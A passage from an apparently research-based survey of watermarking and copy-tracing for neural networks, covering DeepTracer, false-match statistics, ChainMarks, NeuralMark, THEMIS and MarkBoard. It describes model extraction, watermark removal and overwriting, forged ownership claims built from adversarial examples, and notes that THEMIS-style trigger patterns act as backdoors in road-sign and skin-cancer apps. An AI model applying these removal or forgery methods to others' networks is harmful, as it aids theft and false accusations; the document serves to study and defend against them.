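L_task measures errors on ordinary pictures, and L_mark measures errors on triggers. L_intra is the average squared distance between each output and the centre of its class, so reducing it moves the outputs for triggers towards those for real frogs. L_inter penalises outputs that lie too close to the centre of another class. After training, the network treats the triggers much as it treats ordinary frogs, so an imitator who wants to recognise frogs is likely to copy its response to the triggers too.

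In the fourth step, the owner runs a trial extraction. A trigger passes if the marked network and the trial imitation both answer "frog" and an unmarked network doesn't. The owner keeps the 2,000 triggers on which the imitation is most confident, and later counts a suspect network as stolen if it answers "frog" to more than 20% of them.

Watermarking lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point on three small datasets and by 0.5 to 1.8 points on ImageNet. The next table shows extraction from a CIFAR-10 classifier with 85.7% accuracy. Tiny ImageNet is a varied dataset of small photographs.

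| Thief's queries | Thief's network | Accuracy of imitation | Planted answers that survived |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | Same design as the original | 83.5% | 83.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet161, a much deeper design | 83.3% | 42.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Same design as the original | 81.4% | 99.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet | DenseNet161 | 79.0% | 99.7% |
| Pictures of clothing | Same design as the original | 31.9% | 51.4% |

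All five imitations are well above the 20% threshold. The highest figures probably overstate how well the watermark survives, because the owner's trial imitation also learned from Tiny ImageNet, so the owner chose triggers that survive that kind of extraction. Among the accurate imitations, the watermark was weakest when the thief had pictures like the owner's and used a different network design.

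Older marks did worse under the same attacks. When the service returned only labels and the thief used the Knockoff extraction method, 75% of DeepTracer's planted answers survived on CIFAR-10, compared with 47% for the best of nine other methods. DeepTracer's scores of 97 to 100% against an attack that generates its own queries mean little, because those imitations were only 17 to 26% accurate and nobody would want to use them.

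DeepTracer also withstood direct changes to the marked network. In the harshest fine-tuning test, which reset the last layer and retrained the whole network on CIFAR-100, 57% of the planted answers survived. Pruning removed the CIFAR-10 mark only at a pruning rate of 90%, when the classifier no longer worked. Storing the CIFAR-10 network's weights with three bits each lowered its accuracy by nine points but left the mark intact.

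The adaptive attacks came closer to succeeding. In one, the thief knew that each trigger consists of four joined pictures. The thief made similar triggers from pictures in random classes, gave them random labels and fine-tuned an imitation on them. Just over 40% of the planted answers survived. When the thief also knew the four source classes, 27.1% survived, only seven percentage points above the threshold. In Yang and colleagues' tests, a thief who tried to find those classes by repeating the owner's selection method identified at most two of the four.

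DeepTracer's list of removal attacks covers fine-tuning, pruning, quantization and fine-tuning for a new task, but not laundering. This matters because every DeepTracer trigger leads to the same label, and laundering searches for a consistent rule. But the rule here is an arrangement of four pictures, so a search for one small patch might not find it.

Despite its name, DeepTracer shows only that a network is a copy, not whose copy it was. The tests for false alarms suggest that an owner could adapt it to identify the customer. Networks whose DeepTracer mark used a different label gave the original planted answer to 3.3% of the triggers, and networks whose mark also used different source classes gave it to 7.6%. Two customers' copies with different marks should therefore be easy to tell apart. But each copy would have to be trained separately, which took 200 passes over the data in these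 experiments, whereas Leroux and colleagues marked a copy in seconds.

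## When does a match prove that a model was copied?

If the triggers get past the thief's filters and the mark survives any attempt to remove it, the owner counts how many triggers received the planted answer. Some matches can happen by chance, so the owner has to work out how often an unmarked network would match at least as many.

Suppose the owner tests n triggers, and an unmarked network matches each one with probability p, independently of the others. The probability of at least k matches is

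P = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to i = n,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i triggers out of n. With 30 triggers and ten classes, p is 1/10, and an unmarked network should match about three. It would match 15 or more about 3.6 times in 100 million tests.

### When the calculation fails

The result depends heavily on p. If an unmarked network matched 30% of triggers on average instead of 10%, it would reach 15 matches in about 1.7% of tests, almost half a million times as often.

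Networks favour some classes over others when they classify unfamiliar inputs. *ChainMarks* reports that a ten-class image classifier assigned 99.6% of ten million noise images to one class and none to five others. If an owner happened to give the favoured label to 15 of 30 noise triggers, an unmarked classifier like this one would get about 15 right.

Li and Shen (2025) measured how the design of the trigger graphs affects false matches in *Robust and Hard-to-Remove GNN Watermarking via Topological Invariant Perception*. Their watermark is for graph neural networks, which process sets of linked points such as the atoms in a molecule. They read one bit from each of 128 secret trigger graphs and require 94 correct bits for a match. They saw no false match in ten million trials when the trigger graphs closely resembled the ordinary data. When the graphs were purely random, 79% of the owner's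 bits were ones, and 8.4% of trials produced a false match.

Triggers can also succeed or fail together. Suppose the 30 triggers consist of ten groups of three nearly identical pictures with the same label. A network will usually give all three the same answer, so 15 matches out of 30 are really five out of ten. An unmarked network would manage that about once in 600 tests. Li and Shen allow for this with a dependence factor c in their limit on the false positive rate:

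P ≤ exp(−2(1 − c)m(τ/m − ½)²),

where m is the number of bits and τ is the number that must match. For 94 out of 128, the limit is about 0.8 in a million if the bits are independent (c = 0), but only one in 1,100 if c is 0.5. The owner has to assume a value for c, since low correlations between pairs of triggers do not guarantee a low value.

An owner can avoid both problems by drawing each trigger's label independently and at random, with every class equally likely. Because the randomness comes from the draw, even a network that classifies everything as a frog will match each label with probability 1/10, so the simple formula holds. The owner must keep the labels as drawn. Discarding triggers that the marked network fails to learn could bring the bias back, because the remaining triggers may be ones to which other networks give the same labels.

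The owner also has to set the test before seeing the results. Suppose 6 of 30 triggers match, which happens by chance about 7% of the time. If the owner then drops 15 of the non-matching triggers as faulty, the result becomes 6 of 15, which appears to have only a 0.2% probability of happening by chance. Li and Shen warn that anyone who searches through keys, triggers or thresholds after seeing the suspect network has to correct for the search.

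A judge can also set the threshold by experiment. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes three ways to do this. The judge can train unrelated networks and use their highest match rate as the threshold, but an innocent network may exceed it. Using the lowest match rate among imitations of a marked network protects the innocent better, but a thief can get below it with a few changes. Liu and colleagues prefer the average match rate across both kinds of network. With any of these methods, the judge must set the threshold before the first claim arrives and use the same one for every claim.

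### Forged triggers and rival marks

These calculations assume that the accuser chose the triggers honestly. A dishonest accuser can make triggers to fit somebody else's network. Small, carefully calculated changes to a picture can make a network give almost any answer, and researchers call pictures altered this way adversarial examples. The accuser alters 30 pictures until the network gives each one the desired label. All 30 then match, although the odds against this happening by chance are 10³⁰ to one according to the formula.

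A thief can also add a real second mark. Li, Wenger and colleagues (2019) did this in *Piracy Resistant Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks* to small image classifiers marked by the methods of Adi and colleagues and of Zhang and colleagues. With 5,000 of the original training pictures and at most ten passes over the data, they got the classifiers to give 93 to 100% of the new planted answers, and accuracy fell by no more than three percentage points. Two of the four classifiers marked by Adi and colleagues' method then gave only about half of the owner's planted answers.

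Adi and colleagues had argued that fine-tuning would reveal which mark was added second, because the original would last longer. When Li, Wenger and colleagues repeated that test, the second mark lasted longer. On three of the four tasks, it kept 82% of its answers on average, while the original kept 57%.

The owner can instead challenge the thief to produce a network that carries only the thief's mark. *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* points out that the thief might compute a fake "original" by subtracting their own mark from the stolen network, but that this fake would still contain the owner's mark. This argument fails if the thief has removed the owner's mark first.

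Yang and colleagues report that DeepTracer resists counterfeit marks. In their test, the thief embedded a counterfeit while extracting the network. The final copies gave at least 95% of the answers planted by the owner, but matched the counterfeit's answers no more often than chance. However, a thief could presumably finish the extraction first and then add the counterfeit by ordinary fine-tuning.

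### What a date can settle

A more general answer is registration, in which the owner publishes a time-stamped commitment to the network, the triggers and the labels before releasing the network. In Liu and colleagues' scheme, the judge accepts a claim only if the accuser's commitment is valid and predates any commitment by the suspect, and both parties' networks give enough of the planted answers. This defeats forged triggers and second marks because a forger can't make them without the network, which the real owner has already registered. An owner who registers after a thief can still lose.

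Liu and colleagues found a way to make false claims even under these rules. Networks trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes, so an adversarial example built for one often fools others. The accuser trains a network, builds adversarial images for it and registers them as triggers. When a competitor later releases an independently trained network for the same task, it gives many of the answers the accuser claims to have planted, and the accuser's registration predates the release.

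In experiments, the attack succeeded against all five schemes, including those of Adi and colleagues and DAWN. The targets included Amazon's Rekognition, a commercial image recognition service. DAWN determines its wrong labels with a keyed hash, which should make it harder to abuse, but over 88% of the altered pictures kept the same hash input, and the accuser could discard the rest. *FIT-Print* (2025) describes the same attack on fingerprints, where even a simple way of altering pictures let an accuser claim some independent models.

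A judge can guard against this by running the accuser's triggers on several unrelated networks trained for the same task. If those networks match too, a match with the suspect network is not evidence of copying. For this test, the judge must have such networks and be sure that they are unrelated.

### ChainMarks

Another defence is to stop the accuser from choosing the triggers freely. In ChainMarks, the owner picks a secret key K and applies a hash function F again and again. With 100 triggers,

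B₁₀₀ = F(K), B₉₉ = F(B₁₀₀), and so on down to B₁.

Each B is a picture that looks like random noise. The labels come from the owner's digital signature, written in a base equal to the number of classes, so with ten classes each decimal digit is a label. A forger can alter a picture until it gets the right label, but the altered picture no longer fits the chain. The usual methods for finding adversarial examples cannot work through a hash function, so the forger can only guess.

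The chain also lets the owner reveal a few triggers at a time. Anyone who receives B₂₀ can calculate B₁₉ down to B₁, but not B₂₁, so the owner can keep the other 80 for later disputes. This would be useful when many customers' copies share a trigger set. However, Namba and Sakuma's tests showed that noise triggers are easy to filter out.

Adding the watermark reduced accuracy by 0.8 percentage points on two datasets of small images. The watermark resisted forgery and 15 of 16 removal attacks. It failed against transfer learning, in which the thief trains an imitation starting from a network built for another purpose. Four older schemes failed against both forgery and transfer learning.

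To set the threshold, ChainMarks estimates how often a network assigns random inputs to each class. The first phase runs the network on ten million random inputs and counts how often each class comes up. Some classes never do, so the second phase continues until one of them comes up, and repeats this 50 times. For a classifier with 100 classes, 49 never came up in the first phase, and the second phase needed 11.5 million more inputs on average to produce one of them. The probability that a random input is assigned to any of those 49 classes is therefore about 1 in 11.5 million.

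ChainMarks uses these probabilities to calculate how likely a guess is to match a given number of labels. For 100 triggers and ten classes, it gives an 84% chance of at least 10 matches, 0.15% for at least 12, and about two in a trillion for at least 14. It concludes that 14 matches are enough for an error rate of one in ten million.

I think this threshold is too low. The calculation assumes that a guess matches ten labels on average, which is right only if about ten of the labels are the class that the network outputs most often. In about 12% of random 100-digit strings, a given digit appears at least 14 times, and an unmarked network would then match about 14 labels. If the labels are random, the ordinary binomial formula is safe, and it requires 29 matches. The marks in the tests generally did better than that. After the attacks, an average of 67% of planted answers survived with ten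 classes and 34% with 100.

*ChainMarks* recommends an error rate between one in 100 and one in a million. That may be enough to rule out an accidental match, but a forger can try a million keys, or variants of a company name, on their own computer. A commitment that predates the forger's access to the network prevents this search.

### The hashed-watermark filter

In *Hashed Watermark as a Filter* (2026), Yao, Song and Jin set a much stricter limit for a static mark of 256 bits. They accept a claim only if at least 88.29% of the bits are correct, which means at least 227 of the 256 bits. The chance that a forged key meets this limit is below 1 in 2¹²⁸, so even a forger who tried trillions of keys would almost certainly fail.

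NeuralMark addresses a weakness of the 2017 static mark, which lets a forger pick any string and then calculate a key that reads it from the weights. In NeuralMark, the string b is a hash of the key, so any change to the key also changes the string it has to produce.

The string b also determines which weights carry the mark. The owner repeats b along the list of weights, keeps the weights that line up with a 1, and then does the same with the weights that remain. If there are eight weights and b is 1010, the first round keeps weights 1, 3, 5 and 7, and the second keeps 1 and 5. A thief whose string is 0110 would keep weights 3 and 6, so the two marks would be in different weights. NeuralMark uses four rounds by default, then averages groups of the remaining weights to make the mark more durable.

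Yao and colleagues embedded the mark in 13 network designs, including two small language models, and recovered every bit. Accuracy on the image tasks fell by at most 1.3 percentage points. The main forging and overwriting tests used only one of the designs, ResNet-18. The table shows the percentage of bits that matched, with 50% expected by chance. In the overwriting tests, the thief trained for 100 passes over the data, either giving the new mark 1,000 times the usual weight in the loss or using ten times the base learning rate.

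| Mark | Forged string | Owner's string after overwriting, 1,000 times the weight | Owner's string after overwriting, higher learning rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Static mark of 2017 | 100% | 54% | 62% |
| GreedyMark | 51% | 50% | 50% |
| VoteMark | 100% | 59% | 60% |
| NeuralMark | 49% | 100% | 92% |

The last result, 92%, is only nine bits above the limit, and the attack lowered the stolen model's accuracy by about two points. At the next learning rate tested, ten times higher, the mark was gone but accuracy had fallen to 75%. A rate between the two might push the mark below the limit with a smaller loss of accuracy.

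NeuralMark also needs white-box access and a trusted third party to check the claim. It relies on the order of the weights, so the dummy neurons of Yan and colleagues would presumably disrupt it unless the owner could undo them first.

### A standard for measuring marks

Results from different papers are hard to compare because researchers choose their own networks and attacks. MPAI (2026), an international standards body for AI-based data coding, published a technical specification for neural network traceability in February 2026 with a request for comments. In it, MPAI applies the same tests to three methods. The document builds on an earlier MPAI specification of how to run such tests, which the engineering association IEEE (2026) has adopted as a standard.

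The specification assigns roles to the people and organisations involved. An architect designs the network, a trainer trains it, a tracker supplies the marking technology, a distributor passes on the marked network, and a generic user receives it. An attacker is anyone who modifies it, including anyone in the other roles.

MPAI measures three properties:

- Imperceptibility is the relative change in the network's performance after marking.
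- Robustness is whether the mark is still readable after added noise, up to ten more passes of training, pruning, quantization or overwriting.
- Computational cost covers both inserting and reading the mark.

The three methods are a mark at secret positions in the weights, the 2017 static mark, and the trigger set of Adi and colleagues. In the main comparison, the trigger set changed the classification error by 7% of its original value, so an error rate of 10% might become 10.7%. It also increased training time by 63%, compared with 17% for the static mark and almost nothing for the mark at secret positions. MPAI concludes that all three marks last until the network's performance drops. For example, pruning half the weights of a small classifier left 30% of the planted answers but more than doubled its errors.

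The specification is less helpful for deciding whether a match proves copying. It counts a trigger-set mark as found if more than 40% of the answers match, however many triggers there are. With ten classes and random labels, an unmarked network would pass about once in 600 tests with ten triggers, but less than once in a quadrillion with 100. The three measures do not include the rate of false matches on unmarked networks. MPAI also excludes cryptographic tools, so the specification does not cover commitments or signatures.

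### One customer among many

In tracing, the risk of a false match grows with the number of customers whose marks the owner tests. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) corrects for repeated tests with the Holm–Bonferroni method. If α is the acceptable risk of even one false accusation across m tests, the smallest p-value must be below α/m, the next smallest below α/(m − 1), and so on until one fails.

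With 30 random labels, ten classes and α = 1%, the owner needs 8 matches to accuse a single suspect but 13 to pick one out of a thousand customers. For a million phones, the threshold is even higher.

The owner can show that a network is a copy by comparing it with unmarked networks, but showing that it is Alice's copy requires measuring false matches on other customers' copies. Bob's copy, for example, comes from the same original and may respond to Alice's triggers more than an unmarked network would. Fan and colleagues' tests with video frames showed this kind of overlap. Even with those measurements, the calculation covers only chance matches, and colluders can deliberately produce a copy that points to someone innocent.

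An owner can report a short list of suspects instead of naming one customer, which is often more honest. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) tests candidate sources and excludes them one by one. Under its assumptions, the remaining set contains every true source with probability at least 1 − α. The method is meant to find which model another was derived from, and it would be harder to distinguish between customers' near-identical copies.

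Even a certain match identifies only the copy, not who took it from the customer or how. An employee may have leaked it, a hacker may have broken in, or somebody may have extracted it from a lost phone. The owner would need other evidence, such as access logs, to tell which of these happened. In the miqu leak, for example, a copy ID could have pointed to Mistral's customer but not to the employee.

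The customer can also reply that the leak came from the owner, who made the copy and may have kept a duplicate. If the owner alone created the mark, it cannot show which of them leaked the copy. A match also does not show that the use was unauthorised, as the case of Cursor and Kimi K2.5 illustrates. Li and Shen similarly say that passing their test supports a claim about a network's origin but does not by itself establish legal ownership.

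## What does tracing cost on phones and Internet of Things devices?

A company that runs a network on its own servers can keep the weights secret. On a phone or a connected camera, the weights are in a file on hardware that someone else owns, and the owner can take as long as they like to copy it. *SoK: Attack and Defense Landscape of Mobile On-device AI Systems* (Huang, Zheng et al., 2026) reviews the known ways to copy these networks, from searching an app's files to capturing the network from memory while the app runs.

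Few developers make it difficult to extract a network from their app. In *THEMIS*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected 403 Android apps containing networks in TFLite, Google's format for small devices. Developers had encrypted only 21 of the 1,366 networks in these apps.

Most of the files were smaller than 30 MB. A watermark uses a network's spare capacity, and a network shrunk to fit a phone has less of it. Capacity is most limited in the hyperdimensional classifiers that some very small devices use, which store one long vector for each class. *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers* points out that the watermark and the task share those vectors, so changing them for one can disturb the other.

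The number of copies also matters. If marking one copy takes a minute, marking a million takes almost two years on a single machine.

A suspected copy is easier to test when it runs on a device. A network stolen from one app often ends up in another, which the network's owner can install on a phone and test with as many inputs as necessary. No service can limit the queries or close the owner's account.

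### An early mark for embedded systems

Guo and Potkonjak argued early on, in *Watermarking Deep Neural Networks for Embedded Systems* (2018), that marks for devices have to allow black-box reading. In their scheme, the owner adds a signature to ordinary inputs and trains the network to answer these signed inputs in a different, predefined way. Any input can carry the signature, so the owner never runs out of triggers. In *Evolutionary Trigger Set Generation for DNN Black-Box Watermarking* (2019), they designed the signature's pattern with an evolutionary algorithm, which makes many candidate patterns, combines and alters the best ones, and repeats. They wanted a mark that lasts longer and that unmarked networks rarely match.

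Both papers tested image classifiers that are small by current standards. The signature identifies the author, and the network learns it during training, so an owner who wanted a different signature on each device would have to repeat that training for each one. A pattern that works on any picture is also a general rule, and laundering attacks are designed to find such rules.

### How an app store could mark finished apps

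THEMIS is a tool for watermarking networks that their developers did not watermark. Huang and colleagues propose that app stores run it on the apps developers submit. The store does not have the training data, and the TFLite files it receives are read-only and leave out backpropagation, which training uses to calculate how to adjust each weight.

THEMIS works in four steps:

1. Take the network out of the app. If the file is encrypted, capture the network after the app has decrypted it.
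2. Rebuild the network as an editable file, using the format's public specification.
3. Calculate new weights that carry the mark.
4. Put the marked network back and rebuild the app.

In the third step, THEMIS changes only the last layer, which turns activations into a score for each class. Let each row of T be the activations that one trigger picture produces just before that layer. The layer computes the scores

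S = TW + b,

where W is its table of weights and b a list of constants. For each trigger picture, THEMIS swaps two of the scores. If a stop sign with the trigger pattern scores 9 for "stop" and 2 for "go straight", the new target is 2 for "stop" and 9 for "go straight". With S′ for the table of swapped scores, the new weights are

W′ = T⁺(S′ − b).

T⁺ is the Moore–Penrose inverse of T, which gives the best-fitting weights even when no weights fit exactly. Finding these weights takes one calculation and no training.

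The store still needs pictures to put the pattern on. If the app comes with a list of its classes, the store can search for suitable pictures online. If it does not, THEMIS takes pictures from a public collection of AI-generated images, lets the network label them, and builds synthetic examples from what the pictures in each class have in common. Huang and colleagues tried three network designs on four image collections:

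| Data available for marking | Planted answers given | Accuracy lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None, so synthetic pictures only | 80–90% | 3.5–12.8 points |
| A tenth of the training set | 87–95% | 1.9–6.7 points |
| The whole training set | 93–99% | 0.1–0.9 points |

The last row is a best case because it uses the network's own training pictures, which the store is not supposed to have. Pictures found online would match the task less closely. A road-sign classifier lost 12.8 points, which is more than most developers would accept from a store trying to help them.

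THEMIS succeeded on 327 of the 403 real apps (81%), where success meant that the app still ran and gave the planted answer to a trigger. It failed on apps that resisted being rebuilt and on encrypted networks that it could not recover. The success rate does not account for lost accuracy, so it shows that the tool can handle real apps but not that developers would be happy with the result.

For the five apps that Huang and colleagues describe in more detail, marking with their fastest method took between 49 seconds, for an app that recognises banknotes, and almost five minutes, for one that recognises skin cancer. The marked apps classified a stop sign with the trigger pattern as a different road sign, and a melanoma with the pattern as a different skin condition. The pattern is unlikely to appear by accident, but anyone who learned it could use it to cause errors. A store that marked apps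 this way would therefore be adding backdoors to medical and driving software.

The researchers compared 100 marked networks with 100 unmarked ones and set the threshold for counting a network as stolen at 40% of the planted answers.

### Does a read-only file protect the mark?

Huang and colleagues tested the mark against model extraction but not against fine-tuning or pruning. They argue that the read-only format, which also rules out training, prevents fine-tuning and pruning.

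THEMIS is the best evidence against this argument, since its second step makes such files editable. The 2026 review also lists REOM and TIM, which turn on-device networks back into trainable ones, and TYPHON, which rewrites their weights directly. The format may stop a casual thief, but one who wants to remove a mark can get past it with published methods.

Huang and colleagues would restrict THEMIS to authorised app stores, although they have published its code. They add, citing another team's work on a different watermark, that a thief who obtained the tool could only write a second mark over the first, which would remain readable. The main version of THEMIS changes only the last layer, so a thief who replaced and retrained that layer would discard every weight the tool had altered. The mark's resistance to removal is unknown until somebody tests this attack.

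Surprisingly, between 83% and 94% of the planted answers survived three kinds of extraction, far more than with the older marks that Shafieinejad and colleagues tested. The paper does not explain how an imitation could learn to respond to a pattern it never saw, and the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

A thief can also change how the app uses the network without changing its weights. According to the review, which has the same first author as *THEMIS*, converting the network to another format or processing its inputs and outputs inside the new app can disrupt the mark while the network still works normally.

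### Is one mark per app enough?

In THEMIS, the app store keeps a database of each app's triggers and planted answers, and checks suspect apps against it. A match can show that a rival's app contains a developer's network, but not who took it, because everyone who downloads the app gets the same file. *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (2026) notes that tracing a leak requires a different mark for each device.

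The store could in principle run THEMIS once per download, but at about three minutes per copy, marking the road-sign app's more than 500,000 downloads would take almost three years of computing. Most of that work would be the same for every copy, so a version built to mark many copies could be much faster.

Tracing may be pointless for a free app, because a thief can download it with a throwaway account and the copy ID would then lead only to that account. Tracing makes more sense when the owner knows who has each device, as with hospital scanners, factory cameras or company-issued phones.

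### Marking each device in milliseconds

Leroux and colleagues give each device its own copy ID on a shared trigger set, and marking each copy takes up to 47 seconds. At that rate, a million copies would take about 18 months on one machine. *Hot-Swap MarkBoard* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) avoids training each copy by preparing every bit of the ID in advance.

MarkBoard builds on LoRA, a common method for fine-tuning large networks. LoRA leaves a layer's weights W₀ unchanged and adds a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices. Only these matrices are trained, and together they contain far fewer numbers than W₀. MarkBoard adds n corrections, one for each bit of the copy ID, which all share the same A. A small additional network, the router, sets how strongly each correction counts for each input.

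The owner trains two versions of every correction. The clean version Bᵢ only helps with the ordinary task. The marked version, Cᵢ, also gives a planted answer when the input contains trigger pattern i, and the router learns to send such inputs to correction i alone. To make a copy with the ID s₁s₂…sₙ, the owner picks one version of each:

W = W₀ + Σ ωᵢ[(1 − sᵢ)BᵢA + sᵢCᵢA],

where ωᵢ is the share that the router gives to correction i, and the shares add up to 1. If s₃ is 1, the copy contains C₃ and answers to the third pattern. If s₃ is 0, it contains B₃ and ignores the pattern.

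This works only if the two versions behave alike on ordinary inputs, so training penalizes any difference between them. Without the penalty, the accuracy of one image classifier fell from 78.3% to 68.6%.

Preparing that classifier for 10-bit IDs took about half an hour. Each copy then took 4.43 milliseconds, or about 74 minutes for a million. The researchers made 1,000 copies of each of six networks, including a language model designed for phones, and identified every copy correctly. In further tests with IDs of up to 28 bits, they again identified every copy, and the image classifier lost at most 0.73 points of accuracy.

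After a copy was fine-tuned, over 99% of its ID bits were still correct. But if each bit has a 1% chance of being wrong, a 28-bit ID comes out entirely right only about 75% of the time. *Hot-Swap MarkBoard* says 28 bits are enough for over 268 million users, but that many users would take every possible ID, so a misread bit would go undetected.

A thief might also delete the corrections. To prevent this, the owner adds a random table of numbers to each copy's W₀ and subtracts it in the corrections, so the two parts work only together. Deleting the corrections reduced the image classifier to guessing, and swapping some of them between two customers' copies cut its accuracy to 50%. But the random numbers must cancel when the two parts are added for the copy to work, so colluders who compared the sums instead of the separate parts might get around this defence. The tests did not cover that case.

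The triggers are easy to see because they are rectangles of noise at fixed places in a picture or odd strings such as "##" in a text. The thief's filters would probably detect them as easily as they detect older triggers of this kind.

### A million devices and 30 bits

After a removal attack, some of the bits will be wrong, so the owner has to accept imperfect matches. The more wrong bits the owner accepts, the more innocent devices will match.

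Suppose the owner registers M devices, each with a random ID of n bits, and accepts up to t wrong bits. An unmarked network will match, on average,

M × [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, t)] / 2ⁿ

of the registered IDs, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i bits are wrong. For a million devices, this gives:

| Length of ID | Wrong bits accepted | Registered IDs that match by chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
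| 30 | 0 | 0.0009 |
| 30 | 3 | 4 |
| 30 | 10 | 49,000 |
| 60 | 6 | 0.00005 |
| 256 | 85 (a third) | 0.04 |

With 30 bits to identify each of a million devices, an exact match is strong evidence that a network was copied from the matching device. But fine-tuning changed up to three bits in Leroux and colleagues' tests, and if the owner allows for three wrong bits, an unrelated network will match about four of the million devices on average. Their harshest retraining changed ten bits, and if the owner allows for that many, an unrelated network will match about one device in 20.

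Choosing the closest ID does not help either, because if ten of a leaked network's 30 bits are wrong, about 21,000 other devices match it better than the device it leaked from.

The formula assumes that the bits of every ID are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. Drawing the IDs at random ensures this. Consecutive serial numbers would badly violate the assumption, since many of them differ in only one bit. A trigger that gives the same answer in every copy would also violate it, because it takes up a place in the ID without helping to distinguish the copies.

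Two devices can also get the same random ID. Among a million random 30-bit IDs, about 466 pairs are expected to match, so the owner has to check for duplicates before shipping the devices. With 256-bit IDs, duplicates are too unlikely to matter.

### What longer IDs cost

An error-correcting code adds the redundant bits that Leroux and colleagues suggest. It uses only strings that differ from each other in many places. If any two differ in at least 2t + 1 places, the owner can correct up to t errors, because the damaged string is still closer to the original than to any other string in the code.

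Error correction reduces the number of devices that an ID of a given length can serve. Correcting any three errors means reserving 4,526 strings for each 30-bit ID, namely all those that differ from it in at most three places. At most about 237,000 devices can then have their own ID. A longer code solves the problem when the damage is light. For example, a standard BCH code turns a 24-bit serial number into 63 bits and corrects any seven errors. It would cover well over a million devices, but would need about twice as many triggers as Leroux and colleagues used.

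No code can guarantee a correct result when a third of the bits may be wrong. Correcting that many errors would require every two IDs to differ in more than two thirds of their bits. Among any three IDs, however, at least two agree at each bit, so at most two of the three pairs differ there. The three pairs therefore differ, on average, in no more than two thirds of the bits. The 256-bit IDs in the table work because they are random and the thief does not know the other customers' IDs, so the errors are unlikely to make the thief's ID resemble another customer's. Colluders who hold several copies know more, and the Tardos codes designed to catch them need thousands of bits.

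If each trigger carries one bit, a 256-bit ID needs 256 triggers. The extra queries are a small burden for the owner, but accuracy is a greater concern because the network has to learn 256 unusual answers instead of 30. Leroux and colleagues' copies lost up to two points of accuracy with 30 triggers, and the researchers did not try longer IDs. If the loss grew in proportion, 256 triggers would lower accuracy by about 17 points and make the network useless, though the loss might well grow more slowly.

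MarkBoard needs more storage instead. It added 0.46% to the image classifier's parameters for 10 bits and 1.43% for 28 bits. At that rate, 256 bits would add about 14%, which is noticeable on a phone. The phone would also have to run the extra parameters every time it used the network.

An owner can use fewer triggers if each one carries more than one bit, as in BlackCATT. With 100 classes, about 40 triggers could carry as much information as 256 triggers with two possible answers each. But thieves could then spoil several bits by changing one answer.

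### Does quantization erase the mark?

Networks on phones and Internet of Things devices usually store their weights with fewer bits. If the weights in a layer range from −1 to 1, eight bits allow 256 evenly spaced values, so rounding changes a weight by at most 0.004. Four bits allow only 16 values, and the change can reach 0.067. Whether this rounding damages a watermark depends on how easily small weight changes alter the planted answers.

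Quantization, which stores a network's weights in fewer bits, had little effect on tracing in most measurements. When Xu and colleagues reduced networks marked with TraMark from 32 bits per weight to 8, the share of copies they traced correctly stayed the same on two image datasets and fell from 100% to 96.7% on a third. DeepTracer's mark also survived quantization.

Results for language models are similar, but they concern watermarks in the text a model writes. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025) reports no visible difference between 4 and 8 bits for several watermarks trained into a model's weights. The paper's explanation is that quantization methods are designed to change the model's behaviour as little as possible, and the watermark is part of that behaviour. Fine-tuning, however, removed the watermarks. *Watermarking LLM-Generated Datasets in Downstream Tasks* (2025) studies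 watermarks that pass from a model's text into other models trained on that text, and finds that storing those models with 4 bits made little difference.

These findings are less reassuring for a copy ID than for an ordinary ownership mark. A text watermark is spread over many words, so changing a few does little harm, but each bit in Leroux and colleagues' scheme depends on a single picture close to a decision boundary. Neither they nor Zhang, Fang and colleagues tested quantization, which makes weights coarser and is applied to almost every device network. The two schemes best suited to large fleets therefore have no published results on its effects.

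An owner can largely avoid the problem by quantizing each copy and checking its ID before shipping it. With 30 triggers and a million devices, the check requires running 30 million test inputs, a manageable amount of computation for small networks. The check does not protect against a thief who quantizes the copy again.

Another solution is to write the mark after quantization, or during it. *AttestLLM* (2025), which describes a system for checking that devices run an approved language model, does both halves of the job. It trains a mark into a layer's activations, quantizes the layer and then repairs the mark. Rounded weights cannot be trained in the usual way, so for the repair it tries a small random change p to some of the weights, and then the opposite change. If L⁺ and L⁻ are the losses after the two changes, it estimates the direction in which the loss rises as

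g = ½(L⁺ − L⁻)p

and moves the weights the other way. Reading this mark requires access to the activations.

*Security and Real-time FPGA integration for Learned Image Compression* (2025) describes a network that compresses pictures on a reprogrammable chip. The researchers first pruned the network, then wrote a static mark into its weights during quantization, which took 1,000 training steps. The last layer was especially hard to mark.

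### Encryption and enclaves

Tracing is useful only after a theft, so an owner may prefer to spend the money on prevention. The simplest protection is to encrypt the file, but the device has to decrypt the network to run it. THEMIS recovered 19 of the 21 encrypted networks in its collection of apps, while an earlier tool recovered only seven.

An enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a part of the processor that even the device's operating system cannot look into. The network can stay encrypted everywhere else. Huang, Zheng and colleagues' review gives measured costs for enclaves and several other kinds of protection:

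| Protection | Reported cost | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disguising the file (ModelObfuscator) | About 1% slower, 20% more memory, app 3 to 60 MB larger | Somebody can watch the network while it runs |
| A stronger disguise (DynaMO) | 28% more memory | Attackers still recovered 53% of the weights |
| Tying the network to its app (MMGuard) | Start-up takes 50–69% longer | The check runs on the user's own phone |
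| Whole language model in an enclave (TZ-LLM) | First word 5–28% later, later words 1–5% slower | Needs suitable hardware and software |
| A few vital weights in an enclave (NNSplitter) | Not given as a running time | Needs an enclave for the secret weights |

The figures come from different networks and phones, so they give a rough idea of each method's overhead but can't be used to rank the methods. A copy ID like Leroux and colleagues' does not slow the device, but it reduces accuracy somewhat.

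An enclave protects a network much better than the other methods, but many devices don't have one that the developer can use. Leroux and colleagues give this as a reason to watermark neural networks on devices. According to the review, phones still lack a widely adopted way to run networks in enclaves without special work by the developer. Enclaves also have little memory and limited access to the chips that speed up networks.

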